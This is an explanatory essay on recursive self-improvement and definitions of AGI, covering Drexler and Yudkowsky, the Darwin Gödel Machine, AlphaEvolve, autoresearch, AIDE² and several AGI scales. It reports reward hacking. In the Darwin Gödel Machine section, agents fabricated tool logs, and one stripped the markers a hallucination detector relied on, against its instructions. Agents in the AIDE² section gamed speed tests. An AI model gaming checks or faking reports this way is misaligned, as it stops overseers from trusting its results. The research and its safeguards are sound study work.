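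Those tasks include devising training methods, searching for better network designs, building tests, designing chips and monitoring finished products. None of them requires a system that can do everything. One program might find a better training method and another a better network design. Developers could use the method and the design to train a third program that writes code, and the third could then speed up the experiments of the first two. The technology would improve recursively even though each program stayed fixed while it worked and other programs produced its replacement.

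Drexler could point to early examples, since by 2017 researchers had used machine learning to find better network designs and training algorithms. People still had to define the range of options for the machine to search, and he expected fundamental new ideas to depend on human insight for some time.

Drexler calls the end point comprehensive AI services. In a talk at EA Global (2018), a conference of the effective altruism movement, he explained that he uses "comprehensive" in place of the "general" in AGI, which people usually take to mean an agent. He defines general intelligence as the ability to develop new abilities, and a collection of services has it if some of them can develop new services on request. Suppose a hospital needs software to read a rare kind of scan. The services would discuss the requirements with the doctors, gather data, and train and test a program. The finished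 program could only read those scans, but the collection that made it could also meet the next request. If we count the whole collection as one system, Drexler's version of RSI ends in AGI without requiring a general agent.

Drexler thought people would have less to do in basic research than in applications. The search for better algorithms could run fast with little human guidance, but product development needs guidance because somebody has to find out what customers want. He also expected leaders to keep making strategic decisions. A battle or a market may require a machine to react faster than a person can, but choosing a strategy is less urgent, and a system that can make excellent decisions could just as well offer people excellent options.

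The services would therefore do most of the steps of AI research and much of the judging, by running tests, criticising one another's proposals and predicting what people would approve of. People would still choose the goals and decide what to put into use. They would do so by choice, since the design would allow them to hand those decisions over, and Drexler says that his model is partly a recommendation.

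### Whether an integrated agent would win

The main objection to Drexler's proposal is that a single agent might outperform a collection of services, so companies that used only services would lose to those that didn't. Yudkowsky had given grounds for this objection in 2002, long before Drexler's report. He argued that nobody could reproduce general intelligence by adding up specialised programs, and he suspected that specialised AI could not reach humanlike performance even in most single fields. His comparison of a thousand scientists with one very well-read scientist also supports the objection. For example, an agent that followed a drug from the laboratory to the clinic might connect an odd chemical result with a patient's side effect, while two separate services each dismissed their half of the evidence. An agent would also save its users from having to set a goal for every task.

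Drexler argues that a narrow job can draw on broad knowledge. A translation service may need to know chemistry, history and philosophy to translate well, but it uses that knowledge only to translate. He also argues that putting every research ability inside one self-modifying agent would make the agent harder to build without improving the research. Anyone able to build such an agent could more easily build the services, including one that creates new services. Developers can also pool the experience of many copies. If a fleet of self-driving cars covers millions of miles a day, it makes more sense to train one improved version centrally, test it and send it to every car than to let each car rewrite itself.

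This is a good answer to the claim that agents must modify themselves to be useful. It is less convincing about agents that don't modify themselves but choose their own intermediate goals. Drexler's argument that general agents add little value depends on people being able to coordinate services easily. If coordination takes a lot of time and attention, customers may well pay for an agent that needs less of both, even if it is harder to supervise.

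### How AI became broad instead

People designed the networks behind large language models, collected huge amounts of text and trained the networks to predict it, then trained them further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The models did not rewrite themselves into general systems, and no collection of automated services built them. An Alignment Forum wiki entry on recursive self-improvement lists neural networks among the designs for which self-improvement would be harder than for a seed AI, because nobody designed them for it.

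In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about Cyc, the project Lenat started after EURISKO to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded that AI learned slowly mainly because it knew so little. Hanson found this plausible and added that if knowledge mattered more than architecture, a new architecture was less likely to produce a sudden leap. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc's entries were mostly words that the program did not understand. Language models partly support both views. They did need a vast amount of content, as Hanson suspected, but they had to learn it and could not get it from hand-written statements. Progress also came from many groups that built on one another's published work, which is closer to Hanson's picture. This does not refute Yudkowsky's prediction about self-rewriting, because the models were not rewriting themselves.

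Drexler was right about how companies would develop AI. They train models centrally, release fixed versions and increasingly use AI in the research. He was less accurate about the products, because he expected services such as translation, theorem proving and military strategy to be largely separate systems. A single language model can now translate, prove theorems and write code, and companies sell such models as agents. AI systems therefore became broad before AI research was automated, and the systems that now do part of that research are already fairly general.

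### Lermen's complaint about the term

In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Simon Lermen objects to using the term for AI that does AI research. Yudkowsky meant an AI that rewrites the algorithm it runs on. Lermen's example is a model that realises its working memory is too small for research and directly enlarges it. Today's models have no special insight into how they work. A model might notice that it loses track of long tasks but not know which of its weights to change. Lermen expects automated research to consist mostly of what human researchers do, such as choosing data, adjusting settings and improving training tasks.

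He thinks the change of meaning matters because it alters the consequences:

| | Self-rewriting | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Fast feedback, so a very rapid rise in ability is very likely | Slower feedback, though still a substantial speed-up |
| **Goals** | The AI probably understands how its goals are stored, which may help it keep them | Each generation may drift further from the original goals |
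| **Typical failure** | A design that understands itself is less likely to go wrong by accident | A new model may learn to cheat in training tasks that a weaker model built |

Lermen expects people to lose control by default in both cases, with disastrous results. He also thinks automated researchers might eventually discover designs that AI can understand, which would make self-rewriting possible after all.

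Lermen is right that arguments about one process do not automatically apply to the other. If a forecast of takeoff within hours relies on an AI editing its own code, it is not evidence about a laboratory where each new model takes months to train. His claim about the original meaning is less well supported. Good's machine designed other machines, and Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, described a recursively self-improving system as one that tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. Companies now sometimes also count human scientists using ever better software to build AI. Yampolskiy calls that process indirect and doubts that it is self-improvement at all, because the scientists themselves do not improve.

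### Whether a system must understand itself

Lermen treats self-understanding as the difference between two kinds of improvement. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) go further and argue that without self-understanding, AI may be unable to sustain self-improvement on its own. They start from a puzzle that interested the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1940s, which is that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things reproduce and evolve into more complex forms. Von Neumann concluded that there is a critical level of complexity. Machines below it build simpler machines, while machines above it can build others at least as complex as themselves. He linked this threshold to self-reproduction, which requires a machine to carry a description of itself.

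Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-improving AI has a similar threshold. To cross it, a system must be able to form, access and use a sufficiently complete description of whatever it is improving. For example, an agent might fail at long tasks because it misreads the instructions, but believe that its memory is too small. It would then enlarge its memory, get no better, and start the next round with the same mistaken description of itself.

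Their mathematical argument rests on Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can obtain its own code and compute with it. They use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself so it can examine a change before making it. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement. Even a system with a perfect description of itself would therefore need tests, or proofs that work in particular cases.

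As evidence about current models, they cite loops that stop improving. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its own answers, but the gains level off after a few rounds. Other researchers found that models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection": they can monitor themselves to some extent, but nothing shows that they have full access to their own workings or the authority to change them.

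That conclusion is less certain than the mathematics. The theorem shows that a self-describing program can exist, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not by itself show that language models fall short. The loops may instead have stalled because the models lacked a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones, or because training successive models on AI-generated data made their output less varied. Zhang and colleagues accept that the second problem would harm even a system with a perfect model of itself.

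The threshold also matters much more for an AI that rewrites itself than for one that builds a successor. An AI that trains and tests new models, as human researchers do, needs an accurate description of the training process, which the laboratory already has in its code and records, but does not need to understand its own weights. This would be slower than direct editing, as Lermen says, but the gains could still compound.

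### Whether the loop needs a general agent, or produces one

Recursive self-improvement does not need a general agent if Drexler is right that separate systems can share the work, but together those systems must do all of it. The early search tools improved networks only within options that people had defined, and people also decided which problems were worth the effort. For the process to run without people, AI has to define the options and choose the problems too. That requires broad ability within AI research, though no skill at law or medicine.

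Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree more about whether the loop would produce a general agent. In Yudkowsky's account, the seed AI becomes one as it improves, even if nobody asks for that. Drexler thought AI services could build such an agent, and would make it easier to build, but that somebody would have to want it. Whether the services or the agent comes first matters for safety. Drexler thought people who already had highly capable AI services could use them to contain a dangerous agent that came later. A seed AI that improved within weeks would arrive before anyone had built defences of comparable ability.

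## Programs that improve their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve and autoresearch

Programs now run parts of the loop that Yudkowsky and Drexler imagined, some of them for days without human intervention. None of them is an AGI. Each works on code that a computer can run and score, so an automatic test can replace the human judge in every round. Several take their idea from an older design that relied on proof instead of testing.

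### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can change any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change will help. People give it a utility function, which scores outcomes, and axioms that describe its hardware, code and environment. One part of the program acts in the world while another searches for proofs. When it finds a proof that a rewrite has a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone, the machine makes the rewrite, even if this replaces the proof searcher.

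If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching for other rewrites, so the proof must show that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another one. The machine therefore needs no separate proof that its new way of improving itself is better than the old one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one theorem covers all the levels of self-improvement.

Nobody can produce such proofs for a modern AI agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a tool for running tests. The tool might help the agent, or might confuse it if the tool was tuned for a different set-up. Proving that the tool would help requires a formal account of how the agent's language model responds to it on every task the agent may meet. Even with such an account, if the proof's axioms misdescribed the world, the machine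 could prove that a harmful change was an improvement.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept the self-editing but replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It keeps an archive of agents, and each cycle produces one new agent:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and having many offspring lowers it, but every agent keeps some chance.
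2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The first agent could only view or replace whole files. Its descendants could view specific lines and replace a single phrase. Later agents made several attempts at a task and used another model to pick the best one.

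The first agent solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects. After 80 cycles, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Keeping weak agents helped, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored worse than their own parents. Without an archive, the system always edited its latest version, and a single bad edit made later progress harder.

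Some of the improvements also worked outside the set-up that produced them. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the first agent's 20%.

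The agents rewrote only their harness. The model's weights, the benchmark, and the procedure for keeping the archive and choosing parents stayed the same. People had chosen coding as the goal and picked benchmarks with ready-made tests. The system then carried out every step by itself, including admitting agents to the archive. The researchers paid for the computing, ran the system in isolated sandboxes, monitored the changes and did not deploy the agents on real projects.

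A loop that selects for a score also selects for ways of getting the score without doing the intended work. This happened when Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to use the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce hallucination. Agents sometimes made up the output of tools they had never run, such as a log of passing tests. The researchers scored them with a detector that relied on markers around genuine tool use. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which its instructions forbade, without solving the underlying problem. The researchers could catch this because the archive recorded every change. The loop could run without human review, but they could not have told from the score alone that it had failed.

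### AlphaEvolve and autoresearch

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs that people give it and does not edit itself. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores versions of that program. Gemini, Google's family of language models, proposes edits. The evaluator scores the results, and the best versions go into a database that supplies examples for the next round of edits.

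AlphaEvolve has improved some of the software and hardware that Google uses to build AI. DeepMind reported that it made one piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A scheduling rule it found for Google's data centres recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and engineers checked that the circuit still worked before adding it to the design.

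Gemini thus helped reduce the cost of training Gemini. Lu (2026) notes in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* that such feedback can lower the cost of producing later models. But the loop is weak. A 1% saving on a 100-day training run frees one day, and AlphaEvolve gets better at finding savings only if that day makes the next Gemini noticeably more capable. People also choose each problem, write the evaluator and decide whether to use the result.

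Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, is much like the earlier example of an engineer who leaves an agent working overnight. A coding agent edits the script that trains a small language model, runs it for five minutes and keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text better. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on a personal website, the loop ran 700 overnight experiments on Karpathy's own training code.

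Karpathy set the goal, the scoring measure and the time limit. The agent chose the edits, ran the experiments and kept the changes that scored better. Karpathy could decide whether to use the results elsewhere. Like the engineer's agent, this agent was no better at research when it finished, so its work was not recursive.

### A research agent that improves research agents

The most thoroughly tested successor of 2026 is AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves the code for some task, much as autoresearch does. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code.

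The system tests a rewrite by giving the new research agent tasks that involve training models, solving programming-contest puzzles or improving another agent's harness. Every version gets the same budget in dollars, so it cannot score higher by spending more. The outer loop keeps the rewrite only if the agent's solutions score higher than before on data the agent never sees.

AIDE² ran for eight days without human help, tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and put the full history of its attempts into its prompts. The final agent spread its effort over five strategies, and every five steps it tried a different one on its best solution. Its prompts contained a short summary instead of the full history,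 which made a typical prompt between seven and fifty times shorter.

The final agent matched or beat the staff's agent on four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites. One of them, which involved improving a physics-based weather model, was unlike any of the selection tasks.

Cheating became less common too, although nobody had selected for that. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips, then checked whether gains on an isolated speed test survived when the code was part of a real training program. The starting agent gamed the speed test in 55% of 38 cases. The final agent still did so in 32%, and the staff's agent in 39%, which is only three more cases than the final agent. Separately, the system found and repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test failed.

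In one respect, AIDE² is less recursive than the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents write their own next versions. During the eight-day run, the staff's agent wrote every new version of the research agent and never changed itself. The research agent got better at research, but the system did not use that skill to write its next version.

### Changed machinery and better successors

A system can change the machinery that improves it without getting better at improving. *The Last AI Built by Humans* (Duan and colleagues, 2026), as summarised in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), distinguishes structural from effective recursion. Recursion is structural if a change that the system inherits from one round controls a later round. It is effective if the change also produces better successors when budgets are comparable and the assessment is independent. Lu applies the distinction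 to the top level of autonomy, where a system chooses lasting changes to the mechanism that governs its own revisions. A system can have this autonomy structurally even if its changes don't produce better successors.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is structurally recursive, because an agent that gains a better editing tool can use it to write the next agent. It is harder to tell whether the system is also effectively recursive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at editing itself. To support this, they ran a version in which the first agent did all the editing, and its gains soon tapered off. This is good evidence that letting the editor change helps, but it does not isolate the editor's skill, because this run and the full system's run ended up editing different agents, and some agents are easier to improve than others.

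Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, recommend a swap test, in which an early improver and a late one each try to improve the same agent with the same budget. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers could give the first agent and the best evolved agent the same third agent to improve, and compare the results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies of self-improving systems and found 26 that claimed to have produced a better improver, only four of which had made this comparison.

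Srikanth and colleagues ran a similar test, called the ignition test. They took the best research agent from the first half of the eight-day run and started six new runs from it. In three of them the agent did the rewriting itself, and in the other three the staff's agent did. After 50 steps the average scores were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The evolved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the staff's agent, but three runs each are too few to rule out chance. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that a decisive test would cost too much.

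A loop that always keeps the highest-scoring version of a program will keep some worthless changes by luck. Suppose it tries 99 rewrites that make no difference, and every test score contains some random error. The first rewrite has a one in two chance of beating the original, the next has a one in three chance of setting a new record, and so on. On average, the loop will accept about 4.2 rewrites (1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100), and its reported score will rise even though the program hasn't improved.

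AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in its main run, and two and four in two repeats. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the errors are independent, but it shows that the number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress. The results on outside benchmarks are much stronger evidence. Even the final agent contained a rule, meant to stop it from choosing solutions that scored well by luck, that never changed its choice in the tests.

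Repeating the whole run is another safeguard against luck, but few researchers do it. Of the 90 studies in the audit that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, 22% checked the results of two or more complete runs. In a smaller sample coded by hand, the figure was 14%.

Other successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine change how it chooses parents or what it can edit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), judges an agent by how well its descendants do, so it does not have to assume that the best coder will produce the best successors. Hyperagents also lets the system edit the procedure that proposes changes, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits it with gains in several fields. Making that procedure editable does not necessarily make it better. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *What Improves,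 Who Drives It* that a series of ever better agents does not show that the system has become better at producing them.

The result was similar for a simulated robot whose software could also rewrite its own method of improvement. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), the robot carried improvements over to new tasks. It adopted one change to its method of improvement, but repeated runs did not settle whether the new method was better. The new method also failed a safety criterion that the researchers had set in advance. The robot touched the table in two test episodes when it ran control software produced by the new method, which never happened with software from the original method. Such a loop can therefore have harmful side effects as well as helpful ones, such as the increase in honesty that AIDE² showed without being selected for it.

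### What people still contributed

The survey of 1,250 papers by Chen and colleagues sorts systems by what they improve as well as by loop closure. In 393 of the papers, a system improves while in use, for example by revising its answers or its harness. In 340, it trains on data or rewards it generated. Another 318 are about improving the evaluator, the part that determines what counts as better, and 139 are about automating research. The remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

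The Darwin Gödel Machine belongs with the systems that improve their own harness, and AlphaEvolve and autoresearch with automated research. AIDE² fits both groups, since the harness it improves belongs to a research agent. All four have a human on the loop, because automatic scores select the changes while people control what goes into use:

| System | What it changed | What stayed fixed | What people still did |
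|---|---|---|---|
| **Darwin Gödel Machine** | Its own harness | The language model, the benchmark and the way it chose parents | Chose the benchmark, monitored the runs and controlled deployment |
| **AlphaEvolve** | Programs that people gave it, including some that help train Gemini | Its search procedure and the evaluator for each problem | Chose the problems, wrote the evaluators and approved the results |
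| **Autoresearch** | The training script of a small language model | The agent, the score and the time limit | Wrote the instructions, chose the score and decided what to do with the results |
| **AIDE²** | The harness of a research agent | The language models, the tasks and, in the main run, the agent that wrote the changes | Chose the tasks and budgets, and decided whether to use the new agents in products |

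In every case, people also supplied the models, chips and money. Chen and colleagues consider a closed loop most consequential when the system rewrites its own definition of "better" without human review, and none of these four systems does that. However, the survey covers only published work, and the largest AI companies may have more advanced systems they have not described.

### How far an unattended loop can go

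A self-improvement loop can run unattended and still stop making progress. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes nothing would change. This happens because the compiler applies the same method every time and runs out of things to fix.

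AIDE² may have come close to a similar limit. The main run ended at 0.778, and the two sets of runs in the ignition test ended at 0.780 and 0.782, although different agents had done the rewriting. This may be because a better harness can get only so much out of a model whose weights never change. Later versions were not better at everything. The agent from step 85 scored higher than the one from step 47 on the selection tasks, but lower on the weather benchmark and on one of the other three outside benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues expected some such variation because the system selects agents by their average score over very different tasks.

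The evidence that these gains transfer is also limited to tasks in which the agent changes code to raise a score. Improvements from Python tasks helped with other programming languages, and AIDE² did well on a weather model it had never seen. We can therefore infer little from these results about work such as negotiating a contract or choosing a research question, where no program can score each attempt within minutes.

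These systems show that a self-improvement loop can run for days without AGI. Each of them relies on a language model that people had already trained on a wide range of text, so they do not show that a loop could run that long without any general ability. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet only to write code, but the model could also answer questions about law and medicine. Lenat's EURISKO, which stalled, did not have a language model of this kind.

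The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² never retrain their models, so they can't broaden those models' abilities much. After 80 cycles, the best coding agent had no more medical knowledge than the first. To turn a system that isn't AGI into AGI, a self-improvement loop would probably have to improve how its model is trained. Of the systems described here, only AlphaEvolve contributed to the training of the model it runs on, and it reduced the training time by 1%.

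## How definitions of AGI treat autonomy and self-improvement

Whether a self-improving system has become AGI depends on the definition. Some definitions require only ability, OpenAI's also requires the system to work with little human help, and a scale published in 2025 requires it to improve itself as well. If a definition requires self-improvement, every AGI improves itself, but only by definition.

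### Autonomy inside the definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". A model that did better work than people but needed someone to set up and check every task would not qualify. The definition doesn't specify how much autonomy is enough or which human contributions must end. A system could be highly autonomous even if people chose its goals and paid for its chips.

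In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare this definition with eight others. They approve of its focus on what a system can do rather than how it works, and of its use of economic value as a yardstick. But they point out that some parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. They also object that a system has to be in use before it produces economic value, and the law might forbid using a model for a job it can do.

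### Ability and autonomy on separate scales

Morris and colleagues therefore rate what a system can do separately from how independently it works. Like Feng and colleagues, they treat autonomy as something that designers and users choose. The last column of the table gives the kind of AI that they think would probably make each level of autonomy practical:

| Level | Performance | Autonomy | AI that would probably make this autonomy practical |
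|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | No AI | A person does everything | None |
| **1** | Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Tool: a person controls the task and hands over minor steps | Competent narrow AI |
| **2** | Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult | Consultant: the AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
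| **3** | Expert: at least 90th percentile of skilled adults | Collaborator: a person and the AI agree on goals and tasks as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| **4** | Exceptional: at least 99th percentile | Expert: the AI leads, and a person guides it or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI |
| **5** | Superhuman: better than every person | Agent: the AI works fully autonomously | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

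The two scales use the same level numbers, but a system can be high on one and low on the other. Each performance level also has a narrow and a general form. AlphaGo is an Exceptional narrow AI. To qualify for the general form of a level, a system must perform at that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and deciding when to ask a person for help. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best fits most earlier definitions of AGI, while the charter's definition is closer to Exceptional AGI.

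An AI's performance on each task is compared with that of adults who have the relevant skill, such as people fluent in English when the task is writing English. A Competent AGI that could do machine-learning research at its rated level would therefore match the median researcher. Genewein and colleagues adopt Competent AGI as their level but describe it as having roughly the intelligence of the median human, who cannot do such research. The difference matters for RSI because a thousand copies of a median researcher would be a useful research staff. However, a Competent AGI has to reach its rated level on only most tasks, and AI research could be an exception.

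Morris and colleagues define AGI so that a system only has to show that it can do the tasks. They chose this rule because legal, social and safety concerns can keep a capable system out of use. If AGI had to replace workers in practice, the same model might be AGI in one country but not in another that had banned it. Testing for ability also lets developers look for dangerous skills in an isolated environment before releasing a system.

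A self-driving car that handles every road better than 99% of drivers would be an Exceptional narrow AI. It would operate at autonomy level 5 if a taxi company let it drive alone, but at level 0 if a driving school switched the automation off so that learners did all the driving. The software is equally capable in both cases, so the difference in autonomy comes only from how people use it. Morris and colleagues mention driving lessons, licence tests and the pleasure of driving as reasons to use a car without automation.

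Morris and colleagues expect developers to have the same choice with AGI, so a laboratory could own an Exceptional AGI and use it only as a consultant that answers researchers' questions. Even at level 5, they expect the AI to know when to consult people.

The main weakness of Morris and colleagues' framework is that nobody can use it to settle whether a particular model is AGI. They did not propose a benchmark and hesitated to set the share of tasks that a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, rates the framework highly for being explicit about autonomy. But the paper also finds that there is no settled procedure for revising the levels, and that choosing benchmarks and certifying systems remain tied to the company that wrote the framework.

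### A test that leaves autonomy out

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, offer a more concrete test. They define AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on human ability tests. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, ten of which make up the test, at 10% each:

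| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predicting what happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solving problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
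| Working memory | Adding a number to a list and reversing it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Finding the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Deciding whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copying a passage quickly | 3% | 3% |
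| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability consists of narrower ones. General knowledge, for instance, gives 2% each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture, and GPT-5 lost one point, for culture. A total of 100% across all abilities means AGI. A person tries the tasks on a model, decides how many points it has earned and adds them up, so different graders may reach different scores.

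The equal weights have drawn criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent, whatever its score for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead, because a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability. But the weights only affect scores below 100%, because AGI requires full marks in every ability.

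The same is true of the averaging method. As *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out, the total is an arithmetic mean, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because it scored zero for memory storage. A system that reaches 100% under one method also reaches it under the other.

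Models newer than GPT-5 have no official score. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published that November, used the original figures. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but this can't be checked from the published scores.

None of the ten abilities measures how long a system can work without help, though memory affects this. A model that can't store new experiences has to rely on long prompts or searchable notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect them to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. But AIDE² ran for eight days with short summaries of past attempts in its prompts, so the workaround can support long runs when a program scores every attempt.

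### Recursive AI as a separate milestone

Hendrycks and colleagues name several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One is Recursive AI, which can "independently conduct the entire AI R&D lifecycle" and so create much more advanced systems "without human input". Later they describe the same systems as improving without human *scientific* input, which is a weaker condition because people could still supply chips and electricity, and perhaps approve each release. Another kind is Self-Sustaining AI, which can acquire its own resources and operate indefinitely.

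A Recursive AI might fall short of AGI for reasons unrelated to research. For example, it might be unable to tell which of two musical notes is higher, and so lose part of the 1% of the score given for musical judgment. Conversely, a system with a full score would have the abilities of a highly proficient educated adult, and most such adults can't run an AI laboratory. AGI in this sense is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for Recursive AI. More training might turn one into the other, but that is an empirical question.

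Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish AGI from economic success. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered $100 billion in profit as a mark of AGI, but a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

### Recursive improvement as a route beyond AGI

Genewein and colleagues start from AGI without any requirement of autonomy and ask how AI might go on to superintelligence. They set that level very high. A superintelligent system would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The report describes four routes, which could run in parallel:

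- **Scaling.** Developers train larger models with more data and computing power.
- **New paradigms.** Researchers discover fundamentally better algorithms or kinds of network.
- **Groups of agents.** Many AGIs achieve more together than any of them could alone, as people do in a company.
- **Recursive improvement.** AI speeds up AI research.

AGI could lead to superintelligence without recursive self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, or computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, and algorithms need a third as much computing for the same result. Together these multiply effective compute by about 11, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute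 ten billion times. For every copy of an AI that can run today, that would be enough to run more copies than there are people. AI research done by AI could raise this growth rate, but the estimate doesn't depend on it.

They distinguish three mechanisms of recursive improvement, each with a parallel in human evolution. In the genetic mechanism, AI writes better code or designs better networks and chips. Like changes to genes, these changes affect how capable a system could become with enough data and computing power. AlphaEvolve's improvements to Gemini's training code and Google's chips are examples.

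The memetic mechanism resembles human culture and works through data. An AI produces a proof, a software tool or a set of worked answers, and later systems can use the result without repeating the work. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess, likewise improved by training on its own games.

In the cooperative mechanism, agents specialise and the group uses the computing power this saves to run more agents, which can specialise further. For example, if one agent keeps an index of a codebase, the others no longer have to read all of it before making a change and can use the saved computing power to run experiments. Genewein and colleagues compare this with Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food. They are unsure how much this mechanism will matter, because groups of agents today gain mostly from working in parallel.

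Genewein and colleagues list recursive improvement as a route beyond AGI, but they think weak forms of it are already happening before AGI.

AI would probably progress fastest if it could improve itself fully autonomously, and a simple calculation shows why. If the first doubling of AI's ability takes twelve months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take twelve, six, three months and so on, and any number of them fit within two years. This pattern is called hyperbolic growth. If people need two months to review each new version before work on the next can begin, the doublings instead take fourteen, eight, five months and so on. None can take less than two months, so progress would still be fast but could not keep accelerating without limit.

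Even without reviewers, training runs, experiments and chip building would take time, so Genewein and colleagues expect growth to slow long before it becomes infinite. They also doubt that anyone can yet replace the reviewers safely. A fast self-improvement loop needs a fast way to measure general ability, including ability beyond the human level, and no such method exists. If the measure is poor, the system may learn to exploit it, as one Darwin Gödel Machine agent did when it removed the markers that the hallucination detector relied on.

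### A scale that requires self-improvement

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) makes both autonomy and self-improvement conditions of AGI. It rates an agent from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including autonomy, generality, planning, memory and the ability to revise itself. The total score is a weighted geometric mean of these ratings, so a zero on any axis makes the total zero.

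Chojecki measures the rate of self-improvement with a coefficient, *κ = dC/dR*, where *C* is the combined score and *R* is the total cost of the computing, tools and staff time used. If an agent's score rises from 0.50 to 0.56 while it uses $3 million of resources, *κ* is 0.02 per million dollars.

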